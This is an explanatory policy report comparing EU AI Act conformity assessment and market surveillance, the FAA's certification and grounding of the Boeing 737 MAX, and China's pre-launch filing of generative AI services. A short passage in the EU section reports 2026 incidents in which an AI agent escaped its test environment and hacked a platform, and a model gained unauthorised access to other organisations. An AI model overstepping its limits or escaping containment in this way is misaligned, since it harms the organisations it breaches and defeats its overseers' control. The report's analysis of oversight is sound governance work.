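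If a notified body finds that a certified system no longer meets the requirements, it sets a deadline for the provider to correct it. If the provider misses the deadline, the body must suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate and explain why. Providers must be able to appeal, but Article 44 does not specify who hears the appeal or whether the suspension continues in the meantime.

An AI system can change a lot in four years, and its provider needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change after sale that was not planned for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. A system that keeps learning after sale can change without a new assessment if the provider described the changes in advance in its technical documentation.

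The definition leaves room for judgement. A retrained model may become more accurate overall but worse for one group of people, and only testing can show whether it still complies. The provider of a certified biometric system must tell the notified body about planned changes, and the body decides whether they require a new assessment. A provider that assesses its own system makes this decision itself, and an authority may learn of the change only after something has gone wrong.

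A customer can also become the provider. An employer that turns a general chatbot into a tool for ranking applicants takes on the provider's duties, including the assessment. The chatbot's developer would normally have to supply documents and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. Without that help, the employer would have to vouch for a model it knows little about.

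### A hiring tool that passes its own assessment

Suppose a Spanish company with annual revenue of €4 million develops Sift, a program that ranks job applicants, and launches it in January 2028, after the new requirements take effect. The Act exempts some programs on its list of uses if they perform only minor or preparatory tasks, but it never exempts those that profile people, as Sift does. The company therefore can't avoid the rules, as many New York employers could, by deciding that the software had too little influence to be covered.

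The company does its own assessment of Sift. It tests the program on 200 male and 200 female applicants, and Sift shortlists 40 of the men and 30 of the women. The women's selection rate is 75% of the men's, but the Act sets no pass mark for bias. If Sift treated men and women equally, a gap at least this large would arise by chance almost one time in five. The company concludes that the gap is a coincidence, signs the declaration and starts selling.

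Sift soon ranks 60,000 applicants a month, half of them women. In the first month it shortlists 6,000 men and 4,500 women. Women are shortlisted at three-quarters the rate of men, as in the test, but the numbers are now too large for chance to explain the gap. If the men and women were equally qualified, Sift is discriminating. No rule required the company to hire a notified body, which might have asked for a larger test.

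The company later plans two changes. Sift will learn from new applications each month, which requires no new assessment because the learning stays within limits described in the original documentation. Sift will also score recorded interviews. The original assessment covered only written applications, so this is a new purpose, which makes it a substantial modification. The company must assess Sift again, but it can still do so itself.

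### From suspicion to recall

The European Commission's *Article 79* sets out what happens when an authority has sufficient reason to think an AI system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. Suppose women in Belgium complain about Sift. The Belgian authority evaluates the program against all the Act's requirements. It can demand the technical documents and training data and, if these are not enough, the source code. The table follows the case with invented timings.

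| Step | Time limit in the Act | What happens to Sift |
|---|---|---|
| The authority evaluates the system | None | It takes four months and finds that the company failed to correct biased training data |
| The authority orders the provider to correct, withdraw or recall the system | At most 15 working days to comply, or less if a product law says so | After three weeks, the correction proves inadequate |
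| The authority restricts or bans the system in its own country | None | Belgium bans Sift at once |
| Other countries and the Commission can object | Three months, or 30 days for a banned practice | Spain objects that the correction was good enough |
| The Commission settles the dispute | Six months from Belgium's notice, or 60 days for a banned practice | It upholds the ban after six months |

Withdrawal stops further sales, while a recall takes a system away from customers who already have it or disables it. A recall can be almost immediate if the software runs on the provider's servers. If nobody had objected, the ban would have counted as justified after three months, and other countries would have had to restrict Sift too. *CHAPTER IX*, a copy of this part of the Act from the law firm Hannes Snellman, includes Article 81, which sets out the Commission's role in a dispute. If the Commission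 had sided with Spain, Belgium would have had to lift its ban. The Act has no compensation scheme for a company that loses sales to an unjustified ban, so any claim would depend on other law.

Article 79 also has no procedure for returning a corrected system to the market. If retraining Sift amounted to a substantial modification, the system would need a new assessment, which the company would again carry out itself. The Belgian authority could test the new version before lifting the ban, and would be wise to, because an earlier correction was inadequate.

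A certificate would not have protected Sift, because Article 79 makes no exception for certified systems. An authority that finds a breach must inform the notified body, which can then suspend or withdraw the certificate. The authority and the notified body decide separately, so a system can be off the market while its certificate is still formally valid.

Under Article 82, authorities can act even against a high-risk system that meets every requirement. If the system still endangers people, the authority can order the provider to remove the danger, and the Commission then reviews the order. Suppose Sift had treated men and women equally in its tests, but most employers used it with another program, and the combination rejected almost everyone who had taken parental leave. Sift might meet the Act's requirements, but Belgium could still order a change. Compliance doesn't protect a provider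 the way certification could have protected a developer under the first version of California's bill.

If the Spanish company had also developed the model underlying Sift, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, would have handled the case instead. The Office has exclusive power over most systems that companies build on their own models. If Belgium asked it to investigate, it would have up to four months to say whether it would do so.

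### Powers over general-purpose models

No one has to certify a general-purpose model before release, but its provider must document how it works. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes systemic risk for models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in Illinois.

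Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties in stages. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information* reproduces the first power, to demand documents and answers. If these are insufficient, the European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after a warning from its scientific panel.

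The Office can ask for much deeper access than most outside evaluators have had. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Office demand the model's weights (its learned parameters), its source code and everything the provider's employees can access. The Office can also make the provider switch off logs of the evaluators' activity, which would keep the test questions secret. When choosing experts, the Commission must consider any contracts they have had with AI providers in at least the previous 12 months. The regulation took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

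Under *Article 93*, the European Commission can request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a risk that an evaluation has revealed, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can also make a provider's promises legally binding. Although the article calls these measures requests, a provider that ignores one can be fined. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. For a company with €20 billion in revenue, a 3% fine is €600 million. A very profitable company might conceivably pay it and keep selling.

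The July implementing regulation adds a power closer to a veto. In an urgent case, the Commission can order a provider to keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. It needs only initial evidence that the provider has broken the Act and that serious damage to health, safety or another public interest may follow. This power could matter most for a model whose files the developer is about to publish. But the Act's articles on general-purpose models do not mention such emergency orders, so a provider might argue in court that the Commission gave itself a power that legislators had not granted.

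The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary set of commitments that companies can use to show compliance with the Act. Under its safety chapter, companies that sign commit to having qualified independent evaluators test any model with systemic risk, in addition to running their own tests. A company can skip the outside test if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if the company searched early and found no suitable evaluator. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The company chooses the evaluator and makes the final decision to release the model, without needing outside approval. A company that rejects the Code can comply with the Act in another way.

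### What the Commission has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining its powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

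Two incidents that summer were a more serious test. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three other organisations. In September a Commission spokesman said that Brussels could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). But the Commission began by questioning the companies. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the incidents as the first test of the rules. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report, says the AI Office found that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient.

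In November the Commission asked for more details, including how many incidents had occurred and what the companies had changed since, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). By 6 December it was still assessing their replies. Formal investigations could open that month, according to a Bloomberg story cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission has not announced an evaluation under Article 92, a request to withdraw a model or an emergency order.

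Bot Mutiny notes that legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, and it does not settle the question. One difficulty is that the duties apply to models that a company places on the EU market, while an agent in a test environment may run on an unreleased model. If the Act does not cover unreleased models, the Commission could block a release but might have no power over a dangerous model that a company uses only internally.

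### Whether certifying and stopping should be separate

The main argument for the split is that certifiers and authorities have different interests. A notified body that withdraws a certificate may lose a client and draw attention to its own mistake, whereas a market surveillance authority has no fee at stake and no earlier approval to defend. In the PIP case, a public regulator discovered the fraud, not the certifier.

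An authority that acts after sale also has better evidence. Sift's bias was indistinguishable from chance in a test of 400 applicants but obvious after 60,000. The July amendment makes other kinds of bias easier to find by letting companies process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. A lack of such data undermined many of New York's audits.

The split is incomplete, however. If police or immigration authorities will use a biometric system that needs outside assessment, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body. The AI Office has a similar double role. When a system under its supervision needs outside assessment, the Commission entrusts the work to a notified body, which acts on the Commission's behalf. The provider pays but, as in Gujarat's reform, does not hire its own examiner. If the system later harms people, though,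 the AI Office must investigate a product that passed an assessment for which it was responsible.

Critics also object that no independent assessor checks most systems on the list. Defenders reply that the provider must sign a legal declaration and keep documents that an authority can inspect, and can be fined if the declaration is false. The maximum fine for breaking the high-risk rules is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company and whichever is lower for a small one. Sift's developer would therefore pay at most €120,000. If it put its chance of being caught at 5%, the expected fine would be €6,000, probably less than the price of a thorough audit. A ban would cost it far more, but an authority would have to investigate first.

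The Commission could change this without a new law. Article 43 lets it extend outside assessment to hiring and the other listed uses after considering how well self-assessment works and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. Many of those bodies do not exist yet, and others have backlogs. To avoid a bottleneck, the amendment lets bodies that already assess products such as medical devices check AI as well, if regulators have verified certain basic qualifications. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. This uses existing expertise, but some of them have already struggled with their medical work, and experience testing implants may not prepare them to test software that learns.

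Unfinished standards affect both certification and enforcement. Until the standards are ready, a biometrics provider has to use a notified body, which must decide for itself what "appropriate" accuracy or data quality means. Two bodies might reach different answers, and an authority might later disagree with both. The postponement gives standards writers more time, but it also leaves high-risk systems without mandatory assessments for at least another year, and some of those sold in the meantime will keep their exemption.

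The delay in stopping a dangerous system is harder to defend. Sift would have ranked about 280,000 applicants between the start of the Belgian investigation and the national ban. If 55,000 of its monthly applicants were outside Belgium, it could have ranked another 330,000 while the Commission settled the dispute. These figures hold only if the company left Sift unchanged elsewhere, although Article 79 requires it to correct the system throughout the EU. Other countries could start their own investigations without waiting for the Commission. The 15 working days are a maximum, so an authority facing an urgent danger can demand a correction within a day or two.

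All of this depends on authorities having enough staff and knowing about the problem. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 EU countries had told the Commission which office would be their single point of contact for market surveillance, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a Chinese news report that cites a European Parliament briefing. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 employees when its powers took effect. Stein and colleagues had estimated that auditing advanced AI in a jurisdiction of this size might take hundreds of people.

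The Office can add outside experts, and a small team might be enough to examine a few frontier developers closely. But the Office would still rely on those developers for much of its information. In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, the signatories complain that the strictest duties on models rest on the companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check for itself how much computing power a developer used and whether its reported test results are true.

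## The Boeing 737 MAX: delegated certification, grounding and return to service

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can both certify aircraft designs and ground the aircraft it has certified, two powers that the EU AI Act divides. In March 2017 it approved the Boeing 737 MAX, a new version of an airliner first certified in 1967. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months of each other, killing all 346 people on board. The FAA grounded the model in March 2019 for 20 months, while Boeing corrected the design and regulators checked the corrections.

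### How the FAA approves an aircraft

An airliner needs a type certificate for its design and an airworthiness certificate for the individual aircraft. To get a type certificate, the manufacturer first agrees with the FAA on which safety rules apply. It then plans how to show that the design meets them and does the analyses and tests. Finally, someone has to judge whether the evidence is good enough.

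That person is often an employee of the manufacturer. US law lets the FAA delegate its judgements to qualified private individuals, and Boeing employees called "authorized representatives" made many of these judgements on the FAA's behalf. In late 2013 the FAA had delegated 28 of the 737 MAX's 87 certification plans, according to a Seattle Times story in The Columbian about a report by the transport department's inspector general. Three years later it had delegated 79 of 91, and by March 2017 all of them.

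The rules for updating an old design also narrowed the review. The manufacturer has to assess only the parts it changes and any parts those changes affect. After the crashes, the FAA convened the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign regulators, to examine the certification. The panel's report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), found that the procedure for updating designs worked for separate changes but did not adequately cover how they combined or how the crew would cope with them.

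### How the MCAS software passed

The 737 MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, mounted higher and further forward. When the nose is already high, the engines make the control column feel lighter than the rules allow. To correct this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushes the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS took its readings from only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the wing meets the air. If that sensor wrongly showed a high angle, MCAS would push the nose down unnecessarily.

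Boeing first designed the MCAS software for tight turns at high speed, where a small movement of the stabiliser is enough. In March 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, where the stabiliser has less effect, and let it move the stabiliser more than four times as far (Insurance Journal, 2020). The FAA relies on manufacturers to identify significant changes (Gates, 2021), and Boeing did not flag MCAS as one.

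The most detailed account of what Boeing knew is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The table combines its findings with the inspector general's.

| Date | Inside Boeing | What the FAA knew |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator took over 10 seconds to respond to a false activation and found the result "catastrophic" | House investigators found no evidence that Boeing's representatives told the FAA |
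| June 2013 | Staff decided to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, to avoid extra certification work and pilot training | Early presentations gave few details |
| March 2016 | Managers approved the stronger version | FAA test pilots knew; the engineer reviewing the safety assessment did not |
| Hours later | Boeing asked to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual | The official who agreed thought MCAS was unchanged |
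| 2016 | A revised hazard assessment found that a pilot who took over 10 seconds to react could lose the aircraft | Boeing did not submit it |

Boeing kept its original hazard assessment for the stronger version of MCAS because it assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees per second, or about 1.1 degrees in that time, which Boeing considered easy to overcome. The first version could move it only about 0.6 degrees, so a pilot who took longer than four seconds faced no extra movement. The stronger version could move it 2.5 degrees, which took just over nine seconds. A pilot who reacted after ten seconds would face more than twice the movement that Boeing had assumed, and MCAS could then activate again.

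The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies supporting the four-second figure. It came from guidance for test pilots, who know which fault to expect. A NASA study had found that airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the problem.

Boeing had also classed a false activation of MCAS as "hazardous", a category of failure that must happen less than once in ten million flight hours. It assumed that the aircraft would be in the relevant flight conditions only a thousandth of the time, so the system could fail up to once in 10,000 hours and still meet the target. The reviewers objected that the one-in-a-thousand figure was meant for choosing test flights. A faulty sensor could also set off MCAS soon after an ordinary take-off, as it did in both crashes.

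Investigators disagree about how much delegation was to blame. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded reported "undue pressure", and the House investigators concluded that the arrangement created conflicts of interest. The international reviewers said that most aviation authorities delegate, and that the extent of delegation does not in itself make aircraft unsafe if the authority supervises it well. The Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. This is more worrying than a broken rule would have been, because the process did not require Boeing to share its simulator result. An FAA with more staff but the same rules might still have missed it.

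### Two crashes and a late grounding

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. A badly calibrated sensor had made MCAS push the nose down more than 20 times. On 7 November the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots a procedure for dealing with the fault, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software.

The FAA (2020) writes that the same aircraft had landed safely the day before with the same fault, which it took as a sign that an average crew could work out the problem without any warning. But according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, a third pilot who happened to be travelling in the cockpit had told that crew what to do. In a December 2018 risk analysis, the FAA estimated that without a fix, the 737 MAX would have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's life of some 45 years, or one every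 three years.

An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. China grounded the model on 11 March, the EU on 12 March and Canada on 13 March, a few hours before the FAA did.

The FAA was waiting for evidence that the crashes had a common cause. It received detailed satellite tracking data on 11 March and finished analysing them early on 13 March. Wreckage examined that day showed that the aircraft had been in a configuration that would have armed MCAS. China and the EU had not waited for this evidence, and worldwide crash rates supported their decision. Airliners had one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. If the 737 MAX had made half a million flights by then, the probability of two or more fatal crashes at that rate would have been only 1% to 2%.

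The FAA may have required stronger evidence than other regulators did. It also had more to defend, because a grounding would cast doubt on its original approval and on its decision to keep the aircraft flying after the first crash. The Chinese and European authorities had also approved the 737 MAX, but had relied heavily on the FAA's work. The FAA's delay after the second crash lasted only three days and caused no further deaths. Its decision in November 2018 to warn pilots, when it had the power to ground the aircraft, did lead to deaths.

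### What Boeing had to fix

The FAA identified seven problems and required a correction for each.

| Problem | Correction |
|---|---|
| One faulty sensor could set off MCAS | MCAS compares both sensors and ignores readings that differ by more than 5.5 degrees |
| MCAS could activate repeatedly | It activates only once each time the angle becomes too high |
| Repeated activations could overpower the pilots | A limit leaves pilots enough control using the column alone |
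| Crews could not manage the fault and the many alarms it caused | Eight new or revised procedures, and more training |
| An alert that the sensors disagreed did not work on most aircraft | The alert works on every aircraft |
| A rare computer fault could also move the stabiliser | The flight computers check each other's commands |
| A repair had left a sensor miscalibrated | An independent check after repairs, and a sensor test on every aircraft before its return |

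Boeing and the FAA discovered the computer fault, which had not caused either crash, when they reviewed the whole system around MCAS. They also found wires that were too close together. Boeing's first proposal had dealt mainly with when MCAS activated and reset, so a re-audit confined to it would probably have missed both faults.

This time the FAA delegated none of the judgements about the new software. More than 40 of its staff worked full time on the review, which took over 60,000 hours. But Boeing still produced most of the evidence. The FAA analysed over 4,000 hours of the company's flight and simulator tests and did about 50 hours of its own.

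Several groups that had no role in the original approval were also involved. A board of technical experts, some from other government agencies, reviewed the corrections, and airline pilots tried them in simulators. In September 2020, regulators and airline crews from the United States, Canada, Brazil and the EU met at London's Gatwick Airport to evaluate the training. FlightGlobal notes that the FAA's administrator, Steve Dickson, flew the aircraft himself that month.

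Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee found, however, that Boeing had still inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. Reaction times were the weakest part of the original assessment, so these tests most needed to be independent. The redesign made the influence less harmful, because the corrected aircraft depends much less on pilots reacting quickly.

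### The conditions of return

The FAA lifted the grounding on 18 November 2020. Levin (2020), in *FAA gives Boeing 737 Max the green light to fly again*, calls it the longest grounding of a jetliner in US history. Airlines could not resume flights that day. An FAA (2020) notice to foreign regulators lists what each aircraft needed first, including new software, rerouted wiring, a sensor test and a flight to check that it was ready for service. The FAA also had to approve each US airline's revised training programme, according to AIN's *FAA Lifts Grounding Order for Boeing 737 Max* (2020). Under an FAA (2020) timeline, the agency's own staff would inspect each aircraft built during the grounding. American Airlines carried the first US passengers on 29 December.

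Other countries made their own decisions using the same data from Boeing. Canada and the EU let the aircraft return in January 2021 with added conditions, including one that let pilots silence a false stall warning that might distract them. China did not approve the corrected design until December 2021. These reviews gave Boeing a reason to satisfy more than one regulator, since an aircraft that only American airlines could fly would have lost much of its market.

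Boeing therefore had a set route back to the market, which Article 79 of the EU AI Act lacks. The FAA published the list of faults, required a correction for each, and kept the grounding order in force until it had approved every correction.

### Who answered for the mistakes

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems and later changes to them, and forbids managers from interfering with employees who act for the FAA. The FAA may not delegate certain reviews of critical new features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will respond. The Act also created an expert panel on delegation, which made 53 recommendations, 44 of them to Boeing, according to the FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024).

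The reforms are incomplete. The Department of Transportation OIG still lists two of the 14 recommendations from its 2021 audit as open, including one to update the rule on changed designs. DeFazio and Larsen, who led the House investigation, complained that the FAA had also failed to hold Boeing to account over the sensor alert. Boeing had learned that the alert did not work on more than 80% of 737 MAX aircraft, but kept building them that way and hid the problem for over a year. Like PIP's breast implants, these aircraft did not match their approved design.

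In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States by deceiving the FAA about MCAS. The department agreed to drop the charge after three years if Boeing paid $2.5 billion and improved its compliance. Only $243.6 million of this was a criminal penalty, and most of the rest was compensation for airlines. A jury acquitted Boeing's former chief technical pilot, the only person prosecutors charged.

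Two days before the three-year agreement ended, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight. Prosecutors said Boeing had broken the agreement, and the company agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the terms. In 2025 the Justice Department made a new agreement, under which Boeing would pay or invest $1.1 billion, and the judge dismissed the case that November, so Boeing avoided a conviction. The grounding had cost Boeing roughly $20 billion, about 80 times the original criminal penalty, so a manufacturer probably has more to fear from a blocking order than from a prosecution.

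The FAA also took back some delegated powers. In November 2019 it stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAX aircraft, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787. It partly reversed these decisions in September 2025 by letting Boeing issue the certificates every other week, alternating with the FAA. These certificates confirm that each aircraft matches the approved design. MCAS was part of that design, so even perfect inspections of every aircraft would not have caught the problem. The 2020 Act's limits on delegating design reviews address failures in design approval more directly.

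### How far the comparison with AI holds

Brundage and colleagues cite the 737 MAX as a warning against excessive self-certification. The warning is fair, but under the same system of delegation, one passenger had died in a US airline accident in more than ten years, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review. The case better supports a narrower rule that developers should have to resubmit their hazard assessment whenever they make a system more powerful. An AI developer could likewise have a model audited and then give it new tools or let it work unsupervised for longer. If the developer decides whether that change is significant, it has the same incentive Boeing had to call it minor.

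In aviation, a fault that could destroy an airliner must be extremely improbable, which regulators usually interpret as less than once in a billion flight hours. AI has no comparable agreed figure for the risk that a model helps someone plan a cyberattack. Numerical standards can still mislead, as Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds did, but that assumption was specific enough for investigators to test and reject.

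Corrections are also easier to verify in an aircraft than in an AI model. Engineers can specify that MCAS must activate only once and test whether it does. A developer that retrains a model to refuse dangerous requests cannot test every way of phrasing them, and the retraining may change other behaviour. Few developers would wait 20 months for a re-audit. They would probably abandon the blocked model and submit its successor, which would need its own audit.

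Aircraft and AI models differ most in what a blocking order can achieve. Airlines could park every 737 MAX, and the withdrawal of AI models in 2026 showed that companies can withdraw models that run on their own servers, but nobody can recall published weights. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA let the aircraft fly while Boeing prepared a correction, and it could still ground the aircraft four months later. An authority that made the same choice about published weights could not reverse it, and users could ignore the corrected version.

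## China: security assessment and filing before public launch

In China, a company must satisfy the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, before it can release a chatbot to the public. The CAC, which also works through provincial offices, has accepted more than 1,200 generative AI services since 2023, enough to show how approval before release works on a large scale.

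### Which services have to file

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on 15 August 2023. They cover services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. Services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" must carry out a security assessment and file with the regulator. The Measures do not define that phrase, but *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) found that in practice it covers all public-facing AI services, including foreign ones.

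The Measures exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public, so a developer can use a very capable model internally without filing. The Measures also do not mention publishing a model's weights, which cannot be undone.

The Measures do not require the CAC to approve a service before launch. They refer to a 2022 rule on recommendation algorithms for the filing procedure, and that rule lets companies file up to ten working days after launch. Bit Wise interviewed Chinese lawyers in 2024 for *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* and found that officials had added a much stricter procedure for generative AI, under which they test a model and can keep it offline until it satisfies them. One lawyer explained, "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later."

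A lighter procedure covers products built on a model that has already completed filing. If a travel company's chatbot simply passes questions to such a model, the company only has to register the chatbot with its local CAC office. AppInChina's *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, a vendor's guide, says changing the model's weights or its main safety features would probably require a full filing. This test is easier to apply than the EU's "substantial modification" test, but it could miss a chatbot that new tools have made more dangerous.

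### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The Interim Measures are still in force, but the government has added to them. Since September 2025 providers have had to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). A national standard for the security assessment took effect in November 2025. This standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (GB/T 45654-2025), replaced a 2024 technical document called TC260-003. It is formally voluntary, but Pi and colleagues describe it as the de facto benchmark for filing.

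*人工智能月刊* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Merits & Tree, reports that rules for AI services that imitate human interaction took effect in July 2026, and that seven services running on mobile phones had completed filing. For services that run on phones, the 2025 standard requires a security module on the phone that checks the model's output, keeps safety logs and downloads updates whenever the phone is online.

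In July, the CAC also proposed writing the security assessment requirement into a higher-ranking regulation on internet services. CCTV's *涉网络AI、未成年人保护等 新管理办法草案征求意见* (2026) reports that the draft would create a blacklist of serious offenders, whom the authorities could ban from offering internet services.

### What the provider has to test

The provider does the first assessment itself, starting with the training data. Before collecting data from a source, such as a website, it checks a random sample. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the provider must not use the source. It samples the data again after collection, then filters all of it.

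To test the model, the provider writes at least 2,000 questions covering 31 listed risks and updates the questions every month. It also writes at least 500 questions the model should refuse and at least 500 it should answer. The table shows the minimum sample sizes and the pass marks.

| What the provider checks | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data, checked by people | 4,000 items each of text, images, audio and video | 96% acceptable |
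| Filtered training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to the main questions, checked by people and again by software | 1,000 questions each time | 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |

The questions in the last row must include sensitive subjects, such as China's political system, ethnic groups and history, so a chatbot that refuses everything, or avoids all sensitive subjects, would fail.

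The 90% mark applies to the model's raw output, before any filters. It allows 100 unsafe answers in 1,000, which seems lenient, but any filters should reduce the number that reach users.

A more serious weakness is that each test's score is an average across many risks. Suppose a provider writes the minimum number of questions about promoting terrorism: 50 of the 2,000 main questions and 20 of the 500 that the model should refuse. The smallest allowed random samples would contain about 25 and 12 of them. A model that handled all of these badly and the rest perfectly would still pass both tests, scoring about 97.5% on the first and 96% on the second.

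The standard also suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model before testing it again, so a provider may train the model on the questions it later uses for its assessment.

### What the regulator does

The provider submits its self-assessment with its blocked keywords, test questions, rules for labelling training data and service agreement. It also creates test accounts so the provincial CAC office can question the model before launch. Some lawyers told Bit Wise that the CAC had outsourced these tests to other organisations. Others disagreed about whether provincial offices tested models themselves or just forwarded the documents to the national office. The consultancy Tech Jack Solutions describes a two-round review involving both the provincial and national offices.

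The CAC does not publish its own test questions. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2* quotes a press report that officials tested models from companies including ByteDance and Alibaba with batches of questions, many about political subjects and President Xi Jinping.

If the answers do not satisfy the officials, the provider retrains the model and the officials test it again. One lawyer told Bit Wise that it isn't really possible to fail, because a provider can keep adjusting the model and trying again. Unlimited attempts are less dangerous here because the same regulator sees each one. But the Interim Measures set no deadline for a decision and no appeal procedure, so the CAC can keep a service off the market indefinitely without formally refusing it.

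After launch, the provider must repeat its own assessment whenever it makes an important update, but the standard does not require anyone else to test the new version. Providers must also report changes to their filed information within ten working days, but the CAC announced only one changed filing for September and October 2026. Providers almost certainly updated far more models than that, so most updates probably receive little outside scrutiny.

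The Interim Measures make providers responsible for the content their services generate, whether or not the CAC has tested the model, so completing the filing does not give a provider a safe harbour.

### How many services have filed

By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed filing and 105 products had completed the lighter registration, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) puts the totals a year later at 748 and 435. By 31 October 2026 they had reached 1,245 and 955, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). A separate register of algorithms is much longer, but filing there is largely a formality.

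Tech Jack Solutions estimates that a filing takes three to six months and a registration takes two to three. In September and October 2026, the CAC accepted about 66 filings a month. At that rate, 200 to 400 services would be in the filing process at any time.

Nobody outside the government knows how many services have been through repeated rounds or given up, because the CAC publishes only successful filings. The news outlet 36Kr counted 305 Chinese models in May 2024, of which about 45% had completed filing. The others had not necessarily failed, since academic institutions had developed 60 of the 305 and may never have planned to offer them to the public.

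The CAC can process so many services partly because providers do much of the testing themselves, as Boeing did for the FAA, and partly because many products qualify for the lighter procedure. Even so, a lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024 that the CAC was struggling to keep up and was considering limiting the full review to high-risk models.

### Action against unfiled services

Under the Interim Measures, officials can warn a provider that breaks the rules or order it to correct the problem. If the provider refuses, or the case is serious, they can suspend the service. They can also have other agencies block a foreign service that breaks Chinese law. Pi and colleagues write that failing to file can lead to fines and, in extreme cases, criminal liability for the people responsible.

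App stores help enforce the rules by requiring a registration number before they list an app. Products already on sale must display the name of the model they use and its filing or registration number, so customers can see whether the number is missing.

The CAC also looks for violators, which New York's regulator rarely did. In April 2026 it began a campaign against several abuses of AI, including failure to file. Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026) reports that officials acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products in the first phase. It does not give the number of unfiled products. During the campaign, Huawei added a check of AI filings to its app store.

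### Whether the system is worth copying

Defenders say it is better to block a bad product before launch than to act against it afterwards. Wang Limei of the China University of Political Science and Law told CCTV that approval before launch ensures that internet services, including AI agents, have basic security measures from the start. Numerical pass marks also give companies a target, whereas the EU AI Act sets no pass mark for bias in a hiring tool. Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Huawei's cloud company helped draft the Chinese standard. They know the technology well, but they also had an interest in setting marks that their own models could meet.

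China shows that an approval system can coexist with a competitive AI industry, although nobody knows how much faster the industry would have grown without one. Critics expected the system to cripple Chinese AI, and Language Log predicted that the testing would make China's efforts end in "abject failure". The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes Chinese leaders as newly confident in the country's AI after DeepSeek's rise. The critics' objection also applies to US bills that propose approval before release.

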